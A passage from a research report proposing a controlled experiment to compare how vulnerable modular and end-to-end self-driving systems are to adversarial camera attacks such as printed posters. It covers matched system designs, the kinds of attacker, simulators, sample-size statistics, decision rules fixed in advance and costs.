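Kapse's table of published results shows why it is hard to find two systems that drive equally well without an attack. For modular systems, it lists real-world achievements. Boss won a 2007 US government race over a 60-mile urban course, and Baidu's Apollo has driven more than 10 million kilometres. For recent end-to-end systems, it lists mostly simulator scores or path errors on recorded data. Kapse warns that the rows aren't directly comparable, so nobody can use them to estimate S(0) for a matched pair.

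As the table shows, Transfuser scored 61 out of 100 on a public CARLA benchmark, but it scored 100 on the single route that Sahu and colleagues used. Its clean score on that route is therefore weak evidence of how well it drives in general.

### The comparisons side by side

The table includes three comparisons from earlier sections. Its only modular agent is CARLA Autopilot, and none of its studies attacked the cameras of both a modular stack and an end-to-end policy under the same conditions.

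| Study | Systems | Attack | Test | Which did better | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | CARLA Autopilot (modular) and a direct policy | Steering interference | Closed loop | Modular | The modular agent has no camera perception |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | The same two types and a feature-fused agent | Steering interference | Closed loop | Modular under weak interference, end-to-end under strong | The agents measure path error differently |
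| Zeng and colleagues | Transfuser and SimLingo (both end-to-end) | Altered camera images | Recorded frames; closed loop for SimLingo only | Neither under direct attack, Transfuser under transferred attack | Transfuser has untouched lidar |
| *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack* | Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD (all end-to-end) | Roadside patches | Advice on frames from simulated drives | No clear winner | Different image networks |
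| Fernandez and colleagues | The same three | Patches made for other models | Advice on frames from simulated drives | Depends on the measure | No random patch as a control |
| Sahu and colleagues | Transfuser (end-to-end) and Interfuser (hybrid) | Camera interference | Closed loop, one route | Interfuser under intermittent blur | Only Interfuser has a safety controller |
| *RobustE2E* | UniAD and ST-P3 (both jointly trained) | Image noise and ordinary image damage | Recorded data | UniAD | Many design differences |
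| Wong and colleagues | TCP, NEAT and Rails (all end-to-end) | Patches on the road | Closed loop | None against stopping; NEAT against steering with rules off | Different controllers |

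## An experiment that would settle the question

A good experiment would attack the cameras of a modular stack, an end-to-end policy, and systems that combine features of the two. Comparing only an off-the-shelf modular stack and an off-the-shelf end-to-end policy, which nobody has yet done under equal conditions, would leave any gap hard to explain, because the two designs differ both in how engineers train the modules and in what the modules pass to one another.

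### Sixteen matched systems

Every system gets the same cameras, image backbone, driving data, planner network and controller. The planner can be the same transformer throughout, reading a list with one entry per object. Each entry is either a box, described by about ten numbers for position, size, speed and so on, or a learned vector. Four factors then vary separately:

| Factor | Settings | What the contrast tests |
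|---|---|---|
| Training | Separate or joint | Whether training on the plan makes the plan easier to attack, or teaches the network to ignore changes that don't affect driving |
| Interface | Boxes and lanes, or learned vectors | Whether a narrow interface filters out disturbances, or discards evidence the planner needed |
| Memory | Latest two frames, or the last two seconds | Whether earlier frames absorb an attack or carry it forward |
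| Independent check | Off or on | Whether a second source of information matters more than the architecture |

Separate training with boxes gives a modular stack, and joint training with vectors gives a jointly trained planner. The other two combinations are unusual but feasible. Engineers can train jointly through boxes by giving the planner every candidate box, weighted by its score, and restoring the detector's cut-off for the test. They can train separately with vectors by freezing a finished perception network and training the planner on its vectors. The comparison between this last system and the modular stack is the cleanest in the design, because both can use the same frozen network and differ only in the planner's input.

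Even the systems without memory need two frames, because a planner can't estimate speed from one. The memory is a tracker in the box systems and a store of earlier vectors in the vector systems. A direct policy has no modules to train separately, so it would have to be an extra system outside the grid.

The check is a small program that brakes when a lidar shows something solid in the planned path. None of the driving policies receives the lidar data. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a recent openpilot model to city driving, keeps a rule that would not qualify. The rule limits the car's speed behind the vehicle ahead, but it relies on the network's own estimate of where that vehicle is, so it isn't independent. Removing it still raised the number of test scenes that scored zero from 35 to 103 out of 433.

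The shared controller must not contain a hidden check either. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides the planner's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it does this in more than half the frames. When they turned this override off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. A program that ignored its sensors and followed the route at constant speed scored 49 under the default settings. Such a controller could steer an attacked car back into its lane and make the planner look robust. If Zhang and colleagues used it in their CARLA tests, it might partly explain why UniAD lost only 1.5 points to their fixed noise.

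### Equal driving before any attack

Existing systems have very different clean scores. On the same 433 scenes, Gao and colleagues measured scores from 0.12 for UniAD to 0.91 for their own policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixteen systems built from shared parts should have much closer scores, but they will still need tuning.

One way to tune them is to change settings after training. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a UniAD-based model completed between 40% and 49% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, depending only on which speeds it treated as safe and how it chose among them. But a bolder setting also changes how the car responds to an attack. Another way is to train the better systems for less time, but this may change their robustness too. Probably neither method is perfect, so testers should match the systems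 both ways and see whether the answer changes.

They could also keep only the routes that every system completes, but they would then have to measure S(0) in fresh runs, because a system may have completed some of those routes by luck.

Showing that two systems drive equally well takes many runs. If both complete 90% of routes safely, each needs about 620 clean runs for an 80% chance of showing that their safe completion rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. This is feasible because clean runs need no attack search.

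### The attackers

The attack budget should limit what the attacker can change in the scene, for example to one flat poster of a given size at a marked place. Each system's own cameras then capture the poster, and the attacker cannot add noise to a learned vector inside the car. Testers should use at least three sizes, since the ranking can change with the budget, as it did in the steering experiments. A separate test should allow a shaped object, which can also affect the lidar and therefore the check.

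Three kinds of attacker work within this budget:

- The white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its memory, controller and check, and optimises for a driving violation. Where a box filter or tracker blocks the derivatives, this attacker uses a smooth stand-in.
- The query-only attacker sees just the car's commands and improves the poster by trial and error.
- The transfer attacker optimises the poster on the other systems, or on a copy of the target trained from a different random seed, and then uses it on the target.

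The white-box attacker also needs derivatives through the scene to work out how altering the poster changes each camera image. Ordinary simulators don't provide them, but *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects a photorealistic simulator to a renderer that does.

All attackers get the same number of attempts on every system, and the testers publish the results at each stage of the search. Results can depend heavily on the length of the search. In *Off the Rails*, an attack that changed pixels by up to 8 out of 255 raised one planner's collision rate to 32% after 5 optimisation steps and to 61% after 50. In the same set of tests, a limit of 32 gave only 54%, although it allows every change that a limit of 8 does, so the lower rate came from the search and not from the planner.

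The main result should come from where the curves of violations against search effort have flattened. For each system, testers should choose the strongest poster on one set of simulator runs and measure S(b) on another, or luck will make some attacks look stronger than they are. They also need a randomly coloured poster as a control.

### Where to run it

Testers should score runs as for S(b), counting wrongful stops as violations. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the original openpilot model had the best collision score on one benchmark largely because it often stalled.

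No existing benchmark measures everything the experiment needs. The table compares Bench2Drive, the second version of NAVSIM, and AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that renders new camera views from reconstructions of real scenes.

| | Bench2Drive | NAVSIM v2 | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Computer graphics | Real photographs, plus views rendered before the test | Real scenes, rendered during the drive |
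| Do the car's actions change what it sees? | Yes | Only roughly, after four seconds | Yes |
| Do other vehicles react? | Yes | Yes, but not pedestrians | No, they replayed recordings in the tests by Gao and colleagues |
| Can it follow an attack that builds up over ten seconds? | Yes | No | Yes |

NAVSIM v2 is fast, and Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) found in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that its scores matched closed-loop scores well across 83 planners (a correlation of 0.89). But those planners received perfect information about their surroundings, so the result is little evidence of how well the scores would match when cameras are attacked. NAVSIM v2 tests a four-second plan, then tests the planner again from positions near where the human driver ended up. These positions are at most 2 metres to either side, and the developers removed any that already involved a collision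 or leaving the road, which is the kind of position a successful attack puts the car in.

NAVSIM's collision score is also a weak guide. Across eight planners, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that its correlation with Bench2Drive's driving score was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for NAVSIM's progress score, partly because nearly all the planners scored above 98 on collisions. The original version also doesn't count a collision against the car when another vehicle hits it from behind (*NAVSIM*, 2024), so an attack that causes sudden braking could look less dangerous than it is.

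A simulator with real-looking images can still cause a detector to miss a lot before any camera attack begins. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop simulator that generates street images with a neural network. UniAD's detection score was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on the generated ones. The paper tested UniAD with aggressive traffic instead of altered images, and the share of 500 road segments that UniAD completed fell from 87% to 40%.

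Reconstructing a real scene seems more promising. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) put patches into reconstructed scenes and compared the results with photographs of the real patches in seven places. The attack success rates agreed 99.3% of the time, against 93.5% when they pasted the patch onto an image. Pasting badly overestimated how well attacks worked from close up at a steep angle. They tested classifiers and detectors in mostly static scenes, so someone would still have to repeat the comparison with a moving car and a planner.

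CARLA is probably the best place for the main test. Its traffic reacts, and Bench2Drive comes with 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 clips, according to *AdaWM* (2025), which would be enough to train all the modules on the same data. Testers should switch off the steering replacement and fix a second fault that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found. UniAD's next route point was typically 5 metres ahead during training but 65 metres ahead in the test. After the CARLA test, testers should repeat the main comparison in AlpaSim. They should use NAVSIM only to discard weak attacks early.

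### How many runs

Suppose one system commits a violation in 30% of attacked runs and the other in 40%. The number of runs needed per system is

n = (1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.4 and p is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. The answer is 356.

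That assumes independent runs. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenario types (*VECTOR-Drive*, 2026). If a car fails one route with a cyclist, it will probably fail the others of that type. With m routes per type and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, testers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many runs. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, they need 1.8 times as many, or 641. The 220 existing routes would then be worth only about 122 independent runs, enough to tell 30% from 47% but not from 40%. The experiment therefore needs new scenario types more than repeats of existing ones.

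Testing both systems on the same routes reduces the number of routes needed, because testers can compare the results route by route, as Gao and colleagues do. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.4, about 218 independent routes would be enough.

Training seeds are a harder problem, because more driving doesn't reduce the differences between them. If violation rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 10-point gap would be statistically significant with five seeds per system, but not with three, even after unlimited runs. Gao and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1 point, but they measured clean driving and kept the image network frozen. Nobody knows how much seeds vary under attack, so a pilot study should measure it.

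The factorial design saves runs when testing a single factor, because each side of the comparison includes half of the 16 systems. About 45 independent runs per system would be enough to detect an average effect of 10 points. The larger numbers are for comparing two individual systems, such as the modular stack and the jointly trained planner.

### Rules fixed in advance

The testers should publish their decision rules before the first attack. The gap is the jointly trained planner's violation rate minus the modular stack's, measured with memory on, the check off, and a medium-sized poster.

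| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gap of +5 points or more, with a 95% interval above zero | End-to-end is more fragile |
| Gap of −5 points or less, with a 95% interval below zero | Modular is more fragile |
| 90% interval entirely between −5 and +5 points | No difference that matters |
| The check prevents violations in at least 10 points more of the runs than the size of the gap, in both systems | The check matters more than the architecture |
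| None of these | Open |

The rule about the check can hold alongside any of the other rules. The attacker must have optimised against the check, and any unnecessary braking the check causes counts as a violation. A finding of no difference would support the view that modular stacks are at least as fragile as end-to-end policies, but at violation rates of about 35% it would take roughly 1,560 independent runs per system, or fewer if the systems share routes.

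The result should count as inconclusive, however large the gap, if clean driving scores differ by more than 5 points, a query-only or transfer attack beats the white-box one, the curves are still rising when the search ends, or the gap changes direction between the two simulators. If the gap changes direction with poster size, neither architecture is more fragile in general, and the testers should report the sizes at which each does worse.

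The two in-between combinations would show what causes a gap. If both systems that use vectors do badly, the interface is the likely cause, and engineers could keep joint training but pass boxes to the planner. If both jointly trained systems do badly, changing the interface wouldn't help much.

### A closed-course stage

An adversarial poster that works in a simulator may fail once printed, and small robot cars are a cheap way to test this. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used the same 13-second format for every run and logged steering, processing time and frame rate automatically. One of their attacks used a projector to put false lane lines on the track after five seconds.

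The format is worth copying, but the cars had one camera and a simple road-following network, and they drove at 1 to 2 metres a second. Some digital attacks also ran on the car's own computer and slowed its software, which makes it harder to tell whether the altered images or the delay caused the bad driving, a problem that printed posters avoid.

The two main systems should then drive a full-size car on a closed course, with soft targets and a safety driver. Sixty runs per system would be enough to distinguish a 30% violation rate from one of about 55%, but not to detect a much smaller difference. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this uncertainty by pairing real runs with simulated ones. If paired results have a correlation of 0.7 and simulated runs are plentiful, standard methods cut the variance roughly in half, so 60 real runs give the precision of almost 120 without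 pairing. The correlation might be lower under attack, because a small error in how the simulator renders the poster could determine whether the attack works. Tests at this scale can show whether the simulated crashes also happen in reality, but they can't measure a 10-point gap between the systems' violation rates.

### Cost and production systems

The check needs no retraining, so only the eight designs need training, which takes 40 runs with five seeds each. Gao and colleagues used about 36 GPU-hours for their whole training process, so 40 runs at that rate would take about 1,440. The real figure would be much higher, because they started from a finished production model and left its image network unchanged, while fully joint training has to change that network.

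In *Off the Rails*, optimising a patch took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, one poster for each of 356 routes and 16 systems would take roughly 950 to 1,400 GPU-hours per poster size, and optimising through the simulator would take longer. A query-only attack that makes 1,000 attempts on every route and system, with a 30-second simulation for each attempt, would take about 47,000 hours, so testers should use a small sample of routes. Changing every image separately is also slow. The attack by Zeng and colleagues takes about 6.7 seconds per image, or more than half an hour for a 30-second drive at ten images a second.

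Skilled labour for the adaptive attacks might cost more than any of this. The testers could let outside teams compete to find the strongest attack, as in the attack leaderboard that Wong and colleagues propose.

The result might not carry over to production cars, which have more sensors, far more training data and several checks. To see whether the amount of data matters, testers could train the two main systems on a quarter of the data and on all of it. If the gap between them shrinks as the data grows, it may not exist in a robotaxi. Repeating the interface contrast on openpilot, a production model with public weights, would also help. But a company with a hybrid system would probably learn more from the results for the check than from the gap between architectures.

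### A cheaper first version

A small group could test the interface using existing models, since UniAD and VAD both have public versions trained on all of Bench2Drive's data. The group would freeze one model's perception modules and train two small planners on the same recordings, one receiving the learned vectors and the other receiving only the decoded boxes and lanes. Testing each planner with and without the lidar check gives four systems.

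The experiment needs a model that completes many routes without an infraction before it is attacked, because only on those routes can an attack turn a success into a failure. With the corrected settings, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that UniAD completed 11% of the 220 routes without an infraction (about 24) and VAD 18% (about 39). They also noticed that UniAD's planner makes little use of its own perception, so a camera attack might do little harm even if the model isn't robust. SparseDriveV2 completed 70%, or 154 routes, and would be a better base if its scene features can be decoded into boxes. Before any attack, the group should blank the cameras and confirm that the new planners crash.

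Optimising one poster per route for four systems would take about 100 to 150 GPU-hours at the speed reported in *Off the Rails*. With 154 routes, the test could detect only a large gap. It also couldn't measure the effect of joint training, because both planners would use perception modules from the same jointly trained model. It could still show whether reading boxes instead of vectors makes a large difference, and whether the check makes a larger one. If the check prevents most of the violations and the interface hardly matters, the money for the full experiment would be better spent on studying attacks against such checks.
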